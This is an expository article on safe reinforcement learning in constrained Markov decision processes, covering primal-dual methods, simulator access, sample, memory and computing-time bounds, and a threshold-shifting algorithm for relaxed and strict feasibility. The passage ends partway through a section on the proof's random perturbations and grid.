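# Safe reinforcement learning with a simulator or a learned model: samples, memory and computing time

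## Constrained decision problems, simulators and the three costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns to each situation an action or probabilities for several actions. In safe reinforcement learning, the policy should earn high reward while also keeping some other quantity, such as the number of collisions, power consumption or damage to equipment, within a limit.

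An agent that learns by trial and error will take some bad actions. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give the examples of a self-driving car that collides while it explores and a robot that hurts a worker. One remedy is to let the agent practise in a simulator. Another is to gather a limited amount of experience, build a statistical model of the environment from it, and use the model to compute a policy. People often combine the two, and much of the theory of safe reinforcement learning is about how many samples and how much memory and computing time each requires.

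*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, as the usual formal setting. It has S states and A actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s, chooses an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a random next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. So far this is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). To express the constraint, the CMDP adds a second signal c(s, a), also between 0 and 1, and a threshold b.

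Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ below 1. The reward value of a policy π is

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

and its constraint value V_c(π) is the same sum with c in place of r. The problem is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≥ b.

Both values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ). This bound acts as the horizon of a discounted problem. In episodic problems, the agent restarts every H steps, and the sums cover those H steps without discounting.

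In this form, the second signal measures something the agent must collect enough of. Applications more often start with a cost that must not exceed a limit. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that such a constraint can be converted to this form by replacing the cost g with 1 − g and the limit L on the total cost with a threshold of H − L.

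The learner does not know the transition probabilities P. Theorists usually let it know r and c, since, as Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, point out, learning those is the easier part and leaves the leading terms of the bounds alone. With finite data nobody can guarantee the exact optimum, so theorems promise a policy within some tolerance ε of it. Writing π* for the best policy that meets the constraint, the promise comes in two versions:

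- Relaxed feasibility: V_r(π) ≥ V_r(π*) − ε and V_c(π) ≥ b − ε.
- Strict feasibility: V_r(π) ≥ V_r(π*) − ε and V_c(π) ≥ b.

Both hold with high probability rather than certainty, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. They apply only to the final policy and don't limit what the learner does during learning.

The difficulty of the strict version also depends on the Slater constant ζ, the largest achievable value of V_c(π) minus b, which is the margin by which the safest policy clears the threshold. When ζ is small, few policies satisfy the constraint, and a small error in estimating V_c can lead the learner to choose one that violates it. Vaswani and colleagues proved that the number of simulator queries must grow as 1/ζ² under strict feasibility, while their bound for relaxed feasibility does not depend on ζ.

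### An example with one state

A simple example has a single state, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a threshold of b = 8. The risky action gives reward 1 and constraint signal 0, while the safe action gives reward 0 and constraint signal 1.

The discount weights add up to 10, so a policy that takes the safe action with probability p at every step has V_c = 10p and V_r = 10(1 − p). The constraint requires p ≥ 0.8, and reward falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 0.8, with a reward of 2. The safest policy has V_c = 10, which exceeds the required 8 by 2, so ζ = 2. With a tolerance of ε = 0.5, any p from 0.75 to 0.85 is acceptable under relaxed feasibility, but only p from 0.8 to 0.85 under strict feasibility.

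Only two deterministic rules look at nothing but the state. Always playing safe earns 0, and always playing risky misses the threshold by 8. The best policy has to toss a biased coin. This never happens in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always among the best. (A deterministic agent with a clock could come close here: safe for 16 steps and risky ever after gives a signal of about 8.15 and a reward of 1.85. It cannot beat the coin, since reward and signal always add up to 10.)

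An optimal policy needs little randomness. According to the 1996 paper *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint, such a policy randomizes between two actions in at most one state, however many states there are.

### The linear program

A policy's value is not a linear function of its action probabilities, because changing the odds in one state changes which states the agent meets later. A change of variables makes the problem linear. The occupancy measure q(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

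q(s, a) = (1−γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ].

These shares sum to 1, and V_r is just the sum of q(s, a) r(s, a) divided by 1−γ. With ρ(s) for the probability of starting in s, the whole CMDP becomes:

- maximise Σ q(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to Σ q(s, a) c(s, a) ≥ (1−γ) b,
- with Σₐ q(s′, a) = (1−γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) q(s, a) for every state s′,
- and every q(s, a) ≥ 0.

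The third line requires the time spent in a state to equal the time that comes from starting there plus the time that flows in from other states. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that these flow equations are necessary and sufficient for q to belong to some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability q(s, a) divided by the total of q over all actions in s. If the total is zero, the state is unreachable and any action will do there (*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, 2025). In the one-state example, the program maximises q(risky) subject to q(safe) ≥ 0.8 and q(safe) + q(risky) = 1, so the solution is q(safe) = 0.8 and q(risky) = 0.2.

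A linear program with SA unknowns is routine to solve, but its flow equations contain the transition probabilities P. A learner therefore needs estimates of P to substitute into these equations before it can write down the program and solve it.

### The Lagrangian and the primal-dual loop

The second formulation puts a price λ on the constraint and looks for the saddle point of

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of V_r(π) + λ (V_c(π) − b).

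If a policy misses the threshold, the minimisation over λ can push its score down without limit, so only policies that meet the constraint can be optimal. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that under suitable conditions there is no duality gap, so swapping the order of the minimisation over prices and the maximisation over policies leaves the value unchanged. In the example, the best score at price λ is 10 × max(1, λ) − 8λ. Its minimum, at λ = 1, is 2, which is the reward of the 80% policy.

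What makes this form so useful is that for a fixed λ the constraint vanishes. The score is the value of an ordinary MDP with the single reward r + λc, minus a constant, and any method for ordinary problems can work on it. The primal-dual loop alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Find a good policy π_t for the ordinary problem with reward r + λ_t c.
2. Estimate its constraint value V_c(π_t).
3. Set λ_{t+1} = λ_t − η (V_c(π_t) − b), with step size η, and cut the result off at 0 below and at a cap U above.

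The Lagrange multiplier, which weights the constraint signal, increases when the policy falls short of the threshold and decreases when the policy exceeds it. The multiplier is capped, and the cap has to be larger than the optimal multiplier. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) sets the cap at U = 2/(ζ(1−γ)), which is 10 in the example and grows as the margin ζ shrinks.

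In the example, η = 0.1 and λ starts at 0. The risky action is worth 1 and the safe action is worth λ, so the agent picks the action with the higher value.

| Round | λ | Best policy | V_c | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always risky | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | always risky | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | always safe | 10 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | always safe | 10 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | always safe | 10 | 1.0 |
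| 6 | 1.0 | tie, say always safe | 10 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.8 | always risky | 0 | 1.6 |

From round 2 on, the loop cycles through one risky round and four safe ones. This gives the correct proportion of safe play, 80%, but no single round produces a policy that plays safe with probability 80%. No value of the Lagrange multiplier singles out that policy either. Below 1 the agent always plays risky, above 1 it always plays safe, and at exactly 1 every policy ties.

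The standard solution is a mixture policy. The algorithm stores the policies from all T rounds, picks one uniformly at random at the start, and follows it throughout. After 101 rounds of the example, the mixture has an average signal of 7.92 and an average reward of 2.08, which satisfies relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1 but narrowly fails strict feasibility. Vaswani and colleagues prove more generally that if each round solves its ordinary problem exactly, on the order of U²/(ε²(1−γ)²) rounds are enough to bring the mixture's reward within ε of the best and its signal within ε of the threshold.

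*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of mixtures. The learner must keep every intermediate policy in memory, and the guarantee holds only on average over the random pick. In the example, about one pick in five is the policy that always plays risky, which has a signal of 0 where the threshold is 8. In principle, a single policy with the same values exists, since averaging the occupancy measures of the stored policies gives another valid occupancy measure, but the transition probabilities are again needed to compute those measures.

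Practitioners tend to use the policy from the final round instead of the mixture. In the table, that policy would be all safe or all risky, depending on when they stop. Lu and colleagues plot this oscillation on a similar two-action problem. To prevent it, they add a small bonus for randomness to the reward, so that each value of the Lagrange multiplier has exactly one best policy, and that policy is random. With a bonus weight of 0.1 in the example, a multiplier of about 1.14 makes the 80% policy the unique best one, so the loop can settle on it. They prove that the final policy converges in roughly 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations.

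### Expected totals and single accidents

The constraint does not forbid individual unsafe events, because it applies only to an expected total. The best policy in the example takes the risky action on average one step in five, indefinitely, and has about an 11% chance of avoiding it for the first ten steps. Totals also vary between runs. Under the coin-tossing policy, the discounted signal averages 8 with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a run that ends below 8 is not unusual. For a mixture of the two deterministic policies in the same proportions, the standard deviation is 4. Both satisfy V_c ≥ 8 with equality.

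Whether that is acceptable depends on what the risky action stands for. A limit on expected total cost suits battery drain or average delay, but not a fatal crash. Raising the threshold to 10 in the example rules out the risky action altogether, but then ζ = 0 and any guarantee that divides by ζ is void. Gu and colleagues list alternatives that address single events more directly, including a constraint that the total cost stay within its limit with at least a given probability, and constraints that apply at every step. They also observe that most CMDP methods still use cumulative cost.

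### Ways of getting data

How hard learning is depends heavily on how the learner can obtain data. With the most permissive access, the learner chooses any state and action and receives a next state sampled from the true transition probabilities. Researchers call this a generative model, random access, or a simulator. In a similar setup, the learner can put the environment into any state and run a policy from there. Both give the same information, because a one-step run answers a single state-action query and a longer run can be built from a chain of queries.

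Online access is much more restrictive. The learner starts where the environment puts it and sees only the states its own actions lead to. A local simulator falls between the two extremes. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines it as access that lets the learner return to any state it has already visited.

A simulator that answers any query removes the need to explore, because the learner can sample wherever it wants (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose the agent's current behaviour reaches some important state once in a thousand episodes. Observing what happens there a hundred times takes about 100,000 episodes online, but only a hundred queries in the simulator. Even the weaker local access can make a large difference. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement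 Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) restarted agents from visited states where their value estimates were most uncertain. On Deep Sea, a benchmark built to make exploration hard, many agents that had earned zero reward online solved the task easily with these restarts.

The claim about exploration requires a state space small enough to sample every state-action pair. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that when there are too many states to list and the learner must choose from a given class of policies, even a full simulator does not generally let it find a good policy with a number of samples that reflects how hard the environment is to cover.

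A second advantage of a simulator for safety is that an unsafe action inside it harms nobody. A query about what happens when the car brakes too late returns a next state and takes a little computing time. A learner with a simulator can therefore ignore the constraint while it gathers data and needs to respect it only in the policy it returns. When a learner works online in the real world, each breach has real consequences as it happens.

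Such a simulator can be hard to get. Yin and colleagues point out that a learner with random access must know which states are possible, for instance which combinations of position and velocity a robot arm can have, or which images are valid frames of a video game. Local access avoids this problem because any state the agent has visited must be possible, and it can be implemented by saving checkpoints of the simulator. Wei and colleagues add that in complex environments a perfect simulator is often as hard to build as a model of the CMDP itself. They made this point because all earlier model-free methods for CMDPs with proven guarantees had needed a simulator.

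### Samples, memory and computing time

Three quantities measure the resources a learning method needs: sample complexity, space complexity and computational complexity. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li and colleagues, 2006) names them as the essential traits to consider, and defines sample complexity as the number of steps on which the agent behaves noticeably worse than optimally. The term now more commonly means the number of transitions or episodes needed to guarantee a policy of the required quality, which is the definition that suits simulators.

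Samples, memory and computing time trade off against each other, mostly in the choice between model-based and model-free methods. A model-based method estimates the transition probabilities, stores them and plans with them. It stores them in a table called the empirical model, which holds the observed frequency of each next state for each state-action pair. The table has up to S²A entries, or 10 million with S = 1,000 states and A = 10 actions. It needs fewer when data are scarce, since N samples from a pair can fill at most N entries. One planning sweep through the full table takes about 10 million multiplications, a solver needs many sweeps, and a primal-dual loop calls the solver again in every round.

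Q-learning, the classic model-free method, keeps one number per state-action pair, an estimate of the total reward that follows, and adjusts it after each observed transition. It therefore stores SA numbers, or 10,000 in the same problem, and each adjustment requires comparing ten of them. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) records the old concern that model-free methods need more samples than model-based ones. Chen and colleagues report that standard forms of Q-learning still fall short of the best possible sample complexity in some regimes, while model-based methods attain it.

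"Model-free" has two meanings, and the difference matters for constrained problems. In the first, a method is model-free if it stores no estimate of the transition probabilities. Strehl and colleagues found this hard to define precisely, so they instead called a method model-free if its memory grows more slowly than S²A. The strictest form of this second meaning allows only memory of order SA, or SAH in episodic problems. Ji and Li (2023) state in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* that most Q-learning-type methods can achieve this.

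A method can avoid estimating a transition table and still need a lot of memory. Liu, Yang and Vaswani describe their framework as model-free, and it estimates no transition table, but it keeps a buffer of N sampled next states for every state-action pair it queries. Mixture policies can also be large. A deterministic policy for 1,000 states takes 1,000 numbers to store, so a mixture of 10,000 such policies takes 10 million, as many as a transition table for 1,000 states and 10 actions.

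## Learning with a simulator when there is no constraint

An ordinary MDP is a CMDP whose threshold is so low that every policy meets it. A method that can solve every CMDP can therefore solve every ordinary problem too, and in the worst case it needs at least as many samples as ordinary learning does. With a simulator, that minimum is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

queries for a policy that comes within ε of the best reward from every starting state, with high probability. Several methods reach this number. They differ in how much they store and in how loose ε may be before the guarantee stops being optimal.

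### Where the cube comes from

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 for every step it runs. After each step it keeps running with probability p, and otherwise it breaks for good. With discount factor γ, its value is 1/(1−γp). When γ and p are both 0.9, the value is about 5.3. To estimate it to within 1, a learner must know p to within about 0.04, which takes about 56 simulated steps. When γ and p are both 0.99, the value is about 50, and the same accuracy requires knowing p to within 0.0004, which takes about 62,000 steps. The number of samples therefore grows roughly a thousandfold when the horizon grows tenfold.

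The value's sensitivity to p grows with the square of the horizon, so p must be estimated to within about (1−γ)²ε. The number of samples needed scales with the inverse square of that accuracy, which would give the fourth power of the horizon. The power drops to three because breakdowns become rarer as p approaches 1, which makes the estimate of p less noisy. The factor SA appears because any of the SA state-action pairs might correspond to a slightly more reliable machine, so the learner has to test them all.

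In *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2019), Sidford, Wang and colleagues credit this lower bound to a 2013 paper by Azar, Munos and Kappen. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), Zurek and Chen report gaps in the 2013 proof, but the formula still holds. A later bound by Feng, Yin and Yang depends on S, A, γ and ε in the same way, and it covers learners that choose each query based on earlier answers. For learners that fix the number of queries per pair in advance, Zurek and Chen's own proof adds the correct logarithmic factor, log(SA/δ), where δ is the failure probability.

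### Who reached the bound

The model-based approach queries the simulator n times at every state-action pair and finds the best policy for the resulting empirical model. Azar, Munos and Kappen showed in 2013 that this is optimal when ε is very small. In 2020, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang widened the range of ε, and Li and co-authors covered the full range by either adding small random perturbations to the rewards or using a more conservative planner. With model-free methods, Sidford and colleagues reached the bound for ε up to 1, and *Truncated Variance Reduced Value Iteration* (Jin, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2024) extended that range.

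A limit on ε amounts to a minimum sample size, which can be found by putting the largest permitted ε into the sample-size formula. If a guarantee is optimal only for ε up to 1, for example, accepting a less accurate policy doesn't reduce the number of samples below that minimum. Chen and colleagues make this point about the result of Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, which is optimal only once the total number of samples exceeds SA/(1−γ)².

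| Method | Stores a model | Largest ε | Minimum samples | Largest ε if γ = 0.99, S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar, Munos and Kappen | yes | 1/√((1−γ)S) | S²A/(1−γ)² | 0.32 |
| Sidford and colleagues | no | 1 | SA/(1−γ)³ | 1 |
| Agarwal, Kakade and Yang | yes | 1/√(1−γ) | SA/(1−γ)² | 10 |
| Li and co-authors | yes | 1/(1−γ) | SA/(1−γ) | 100 |
| Jin and colleagues | no | 1/√(1−γ) | SA/(1−γ)² | 10 |
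| Zurek and Chen | yes | 1/(1−γ) | SA/(1−γ) | 100 |

Values in the last column run from 0 to 100, so an ε of 100 covers every case. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) also gives SA/(1−γ), the minimum sample size for the full range of ε, as the starting sample size for the empirical-model approach.

What held the model-based proofs back was a statistical dependence. Planning in the empirical model produces an estimated value for every state, and those estimates depend on the very samples whose error the proof has to bound. The usual inequalities for averages don't allow that. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang got around it by cutting out one state at a time. They replaced a state with a dead end worth a fixed amount u, so that the values elsewhere no longer depended on the samples drawn there. Nobody knows the right u in advance, so they checked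 a grid of candidates, and the size of the grid added a logarithmic term to the bound. Zurek and Chen found that the error in question equals a quantity that rises steadily with u. Bounding it at two points, one on each side of the right u, is then enough. Their result needs neither the grid nor the perturbed rewards, and it puts the sufficient number of samples per pair at

n = 37² × log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ ε²).

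This settles the question up to constant factors, but if we ignore a small difference inside the logarithms, the number of samples that Zurek and Chen prove sufficient is nearly 100 million times the number they prove necessary. The formulas are therefore a good guide to how the number of samples needed grows as the horizon lengthens or ε shrinks, but not to how many samples to plan for in practice.

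### How much room a model takes

A dense transition table has S²A entries, no matter how few samples the learner has drawn. A sparse table stores only the observed next states and their counts, so it has at most as many entries as the smaller of S²A and the total number of samples.

Jin and colleagues estimate that model-based methods need memory on the order of the sample count, SA/((1−γ)³ε²). This holds if the method stores every sample, or while there are far fewer samples than the S²A cells in a table of transition counts. Once next states start to repeat, a repeated transition only increases an existing count, so the table never needs more than S²A entries.

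With S = 1,000, A = 10 and γ = 0.9, the two sizes meet at ε = 1, where the formula without its constants gives 1,000 samples per pair, as many as there are states. Loosening ε to 5 brings this down to 40 samples per pair, and the model then has at most 400,000 entries instead of 10 million. Tightening ε to 0.1 takes a hundred times as many samples as ε = 1, but the table stays at 10 million. (A sparse entry also has to record which next state it refers to, so it costs about two numbers where a dense one costs one.)

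The environment can further limit the size of a learned model. If every action leads to one of at most five next states, as moves on a grid do, the model has at most five nonzero entries per state-action pair, or 50,000 in this problem, however many samples are drawn. A table of action values has SA = 10,000 entries, which isn't much less. Saving memory is therefore a strong reason to use model-free methods mainly when a single action can lead to many different states.

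Planning in the stored model also takes time, though less than it once did. Classic value iteration on a dense table takes on the order of S²A/(1−γ) operations. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) lists a faster method that samples from the known table and takes on the order of S²A + S^1.5 A/(1−γ). For 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, that is about 40 million operations instead of a billion, ignoring logarithmic factors and the extra work a constraint would add. The paper's own algorithms find the exact optimum of a known model. A learner has little need for that precision because its model is only an estimate, and Zurek and Chen's guarantee holds for any policy within 1/((1−γ)n) of the empirical model's optimum.

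### Variance-reduced value iteration

Model-free methods with a simulator start from value iteration, which keeps an estimate v(s) of each state's value and repeatedly applies the update

v_new(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) ].

Each sweep of value iteration over the states multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. The sum in each update is the expected value of the next state under the transition probabilities P. A learner that doesn't know P can replace this sum with the average value of next states sampled from the simulator, and it never has to store a model.

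Doing this directly wastes samples. Errors build up over about 1/(1−γ) sweeps, so each average has to be accurate to about (1−γ)ε, while the values that go into it range up to 1/(1−γ). The number of samples for each pair in each sweep is the square of the ratio of range to accuracy, or 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). Multiplying by the number of sweeps gives 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²), which grows with the fifth power of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 100,000 samples per pair, compared with 1,000 for the lower bound.

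Most of this effort goes into measuring the same thing again and again, because the values change little from one sweep to the next. Variance reduction exploits that:

1. Start a round with values v₀ that lie within u of the true optimal values.
2. For every pair, draw a large batch of next states, average v₀ over them, store the average as x(s, a), and throw the samples away.
3. In each sweep, draw a small fresh batch and average only the change, v(s′) − v₀(s′). Add this to x(s, a) and use the total in the update.
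4. After about 1/(1−γ) sweeps the error is at most u/2. Take the current values as the new v₀, halve u, and go back to step 2.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and u = 2, so each average must be accurate to about 0.2. Values range up to 10, so estimating an expected value from scratch takes about (10/0.2)² = 2,500 samples. The changes are at most 2, so estimating an expected change takes about (2/0.2)² = 100. In the next round u = 1, and an expected value takes about 10,000 samples while an expected change still takes about 100. The learner draws the larger number of samples once per round instead of once per sweep. Four rounds reduce an initial error of 10 to below 1. The learner keeps only a few tables with S or SA entries.

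This alone doesn't reach the lower bound, because the large batch in the last round still needs 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair if one assumes that the next state's value is as unpredictable as its range allows. Sidford and colleagues reduced the fourth power to a third by using the variance of that value instead of its range. The total reward of a run cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which limits the combined variance of all its steps, so the next state's value can be highly unpredictable at some steps but not at every step.

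Turning value estimates into a policy can magnify their error. If every value is known to within ε and the policy picks the action that looks best in each state, it can fall short of the optimum by as much as ε/(1−γ), or 10ε at γ = 0.9. The algorithm avoids this loss by shifting each estimate down by its margin of error and replacing the stored action in a state only when the value there goes up. The stored values then never exceed what the stored policy earns, so if they are within ε of the optimum, the policy is too.

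The total comes to

SA × [ 1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/(1−γ)³ ]

samples, with computing time in proportion and memory of order SA. The first term pays for the large batches and the second for the small ones. For ε up to 1 the first term is at least as large, and the method is optimal up to logarithms. Above 1 the second term takes over, and it doesn't shrink however crude a policy the learner will accept. Sidford and colleagues also give a version for episodes of H steps, which takes on the order of H³SA/ε² samples.

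### Truncation

Jin and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed in the small batches. Their algorithm measures the change since the previous sweep, v_t − v_{t−1}, instead of the change since the start of the round, and keeps a running total. Successive changes ought to be small, and independent errors in a running total partly cancel.

A single state's value can jump by as much as u in one sweep, and if different states jump in different sweeps, the saving disappears. The algorithm therefore lets no value rise by more than (1−γ)u per sweep. This cap does not reduce the guaranteed worst-case progress, because ordinary value iteration is only guaranteed to cut an error of u to γu per sweep, a reduction of (1−γ)u.

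With the cap in place, each sampled change is at most (1−γ)u, and the running total has to be accurate to a fixed fraction of the same amount. Over 1/(1−γ) sweeps, about 1/(1−γ) samples per pair in each sweep are enough, where the earlier method used 1/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.9 that means 10 instead of 100. The total becomes

SA × [ 1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/(1−γ)² ],

which is optimal up to logarithms for ε as large as 1/√(1−γ). The running time is nearly linear in the number of samples, and memory stays at order SA.

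The constants again make the result somewhat less favorable. With 10,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and a 1% chance of failure, the algorithm as written takes about 78,000 samples per pair in each sweep, not 10. Jin and colleagues leave open whether their techniques are useful in practice.

Some problems are also much easier than the worst case. If the optimal values of all states lie within 1 of each other, the leading term falls to SA/((1−γ)²ε²). This happens, for example, when the next state comes from the same distribution whatever the agent does. To benefit, the learner must know beforehand a bound on how much the optimal values differ.

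### The gap that remains

For ε above 1/√(1−γ), the truncated method still draws SA/(1−γ)² samples, while a learner that stores a model needs fewer as ε grows. At γ = 0.99, the formulas give 10,000 samples per state-action pair without a model at both ε = 20 and ε = 50. With a model, they give 2,500 at ε = 20 and 400 at ε = 50.

The gap affects errors larger than a fraction √(1−γ) of the full range of values. That fraction shrinks as the horizon grows, from 32% at γ = 0.9 to 10% at γ = 0.99 and 3% at γ = 0.999, so for long horizons the gap includes errors that people might well accept. Jin and colleagues describe closing the gap as an open problem. Reducing the second term to SA/(1−γ) would close it, and would also give the first running time nearly linear in the number of samples for every ε.

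No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reached the optimal sample count at large ε without storing a model. *Reusing Samples in Variance Reduction* (Jin, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, comes closest. It breaks a long-horizon problem into a sequence of shorter-horizon ones and uses the same simulator samples for all of them. Reusing samples normally creates the kind of dependence that troubled the model-based proofs. To avoid this, the algorithm adds a little random noise to each intermediate answer, which hides nearly all trace of the samples behind it, so the next problem can safely use them again. The number of queries falls from SA/(1−γ)² to SA/α², for any α the user picks between 1−γ and 1. In exchange, the algorithm has to multiply a vector by the true transition matrix about α/(1−γ) times. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, that means 100 queries per state-action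 pair instead of 10,000, plus ten multiplications. This may be a good trade for someone who already has the transition matrix, but a learner with only a simulator can't do the multiplications, so storing a model is still its only proven way to reach the optimal sample count at large ε.

### The same memory without a simulator

All of these methods can query any state-action pair any number of times, which an online learner cannot do. Online learning is usually measured by regret, the sum over all steps of the gap between the best achievable value from the current state and the value of the learner's current policy there. After T steps, the best possible regret is of order √(SAT/(1−γ)³). Dividing by T and setting the average gap equal to ε gives T = SA/((1−γ)³ε²), the same expression as the simulator bound.

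Ji and Li's Q-SlowSwitch-Adv (2023) was the first model-free algorithm to achieve this regret in discounted problems, with memory of order SA. It is a form of Q-learning that borrows the idea behind variance reduction, keeping a reference estimate of the values and separately learning the difference from it. It also changes its policy only occasionally, hence the "slow switch" in its name.

The guarantee starts only after about SA/(1−γ)^13 steps. This burn-in grows only linearly with SA, and Ji and Li describe it as short, but it also grows with the 13th power of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). For 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, it is about 10^17 steps, or more than 3,000 years at a million steps per second. Without the burn-in, the regret formula would give an average gap of 1 after 10 million steps. The exponent 13 comes from the proof, and the algorithm may do well much sooner, but the theorem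 doesn't guarantee this.

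## Estimating a model from simulator samples and planning in it

A learner with a simulator and enough memory to store a model can handle a constraint directly by estimating the transition probabilities and solving the constrained problem with those estimates. Because of estimation errors, however, a policy that meets the threshold in the empirical model may miss it in the real environment, and the best policy may seem to miss the threshold when it actually meets it. The proofs for ordinary MDPs also don't extend easily to this problem, because they rely on a best policy that picks one action in each state, and the best constrained policy may have to randomize.

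Vaswani and colleagues designed an algorithm that avoids these problems. They proved that under relaxed feasibility it needs no more samples than learning without a constraint, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Strict feasibility requires more samples.

### The algorithm

1. Query the simulator N times at every state-action pair and record how often each next state follows. These frequencies form the empirical model.
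2. Add a small random number, between 0 and ω, to each reward.
3. Replace the threshold b with b′, which is slightly lower than b for relaxed feasibility and slightly higher for strict feasibility.
4. Choose a cap U for the multiplier λ and lay out a grid of evenly spaced values from 0 to U.
5. Start at λ = 0. In each of T rounds, find the best policy in the empirical model for the single reward r + λc, and compute its constraint value there. Lower λ if that value exceeds b′, raise it if the value falls short, and round the result to the nearest grid point.
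6. Return the mixture of the T policies.

This algorithm adds the random numbers, the shifted threshold and the grid to the primal-dual loop. All the queries happen in step 1, and the later steps use only the stored model. N therefore determines the sample complexity, while T affects only computing time and memory. Step 5 can use any exact planner for ordinary MDPs.

### Shifting the threshold

For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm plans with the threshold b′ = b − 3ε/8. Suppose N is large enough that the estimated constraint values of the true optimal policy and the returned mixture are both within 3ε/8 of their true values. The optimal policy is then still feasible in the empirical model, because its estimated value is at least b′. The loop runs until the mixture's estimated value is at least b′ − ε/4 = b − 5ε/8. Its true value can be at most 3ε/8 lower, so it is at least b − ε, as the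 definition requires. In the one-state example, with b = 8 and ε = 0.5, b′ is 7.8125.

The allowance for lost reward has four equal parts of ε/4. One pays for the random numbers added to the rewards, one for stopping after T rounds, and two for errors in estimating the reward of the best policy and of the mixture. Every estimate therefore has to be accurate to a fixed fraction of ε, and the total number of samples is of order

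SA / ((1−γ)³ε²).

Strict feasibility requires a higher threshold, b′ = b + Δ, so that estimation errors cannot push the true value below b. This is constraint tightening, and it costs reward. The optimal multiplier λ* is the rate at which the best reward falls as the threshold rises. It cannot be very large. At the price λ*, the safest policy collects λ* times its margin, and that cannot exceed the range of possible rewards, 1/(1−γ). Allowing for estimation error, the proof bounds λ* by roughly 2/(ζ(1−γ)). To keep the lost reward below a fraction of ε, Δ must be of order ε(1−γ)ζ. (The theorem gives the constant as 1/20 and the proof uses 1/40. Both are small enough for the argument to work.)

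The constraint values now have to be accurate to about Δ instead of ε. Putting ε(1−γ)ζ in place of ε in the relaxed formula gives

SA / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²),

which matches the lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for strict feasibility, up to logarithmic factors. The strict version takes 1/((1−γ)²ζ²) times as many samples as the relaxed one, or 25 times as many at γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2.

In the one-state example, with ε = 0.5 and ζ = 2, the smaller constant gives Δ = 0.0025, so the algorithm plans for a threshold of 8.0025. This is more cautious than the problem requires, because the algorithm plans for the worst multiplier that the margin ζ permits. The true multiplier is 1, and shifting the threshold by 0.05 would still keep the lost reward within the allowance. With the true multiplier as input, the algorithm could tolerate errors 20 times larger and use about 1/400 as many samples.

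Setting Δ requires an estimate of ζ, and Vaswani and colleagues show how to get one to within 20%. The learner treats c as the reward and solves the resulting ordinary problem repeatedly, starting with a tolerance of 1/(1−γ) and halving it each time. It stops when the estimated margin is at least nine times the tolerance. This takes on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) extra queries, which never exceeds the order of the main strict bound because ε is at most 1/(1−γ).

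The constants are large here as well. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the relaxed formula gives 1,000 samples per state-action pair without constants. With the constants from the proof and a failure probability of at most 4%, it gives roughly 300 million. Zurek and Chen's theorem for ordinary MDPs requires about 23 million for a problem of the same size. The sample counts for the two problems grow in the same way, but the proven number is about 13 times larger with a constraint.

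### What the random numbers and the grid do

The random numbers and the grid are included to make the proof work. As in ordinary MDPs, the policies depend on the same samples whose errors the proof has to bound. The proof again deals with this by replacing part of the model with an absorbing state with value u and covering many possible values of u.

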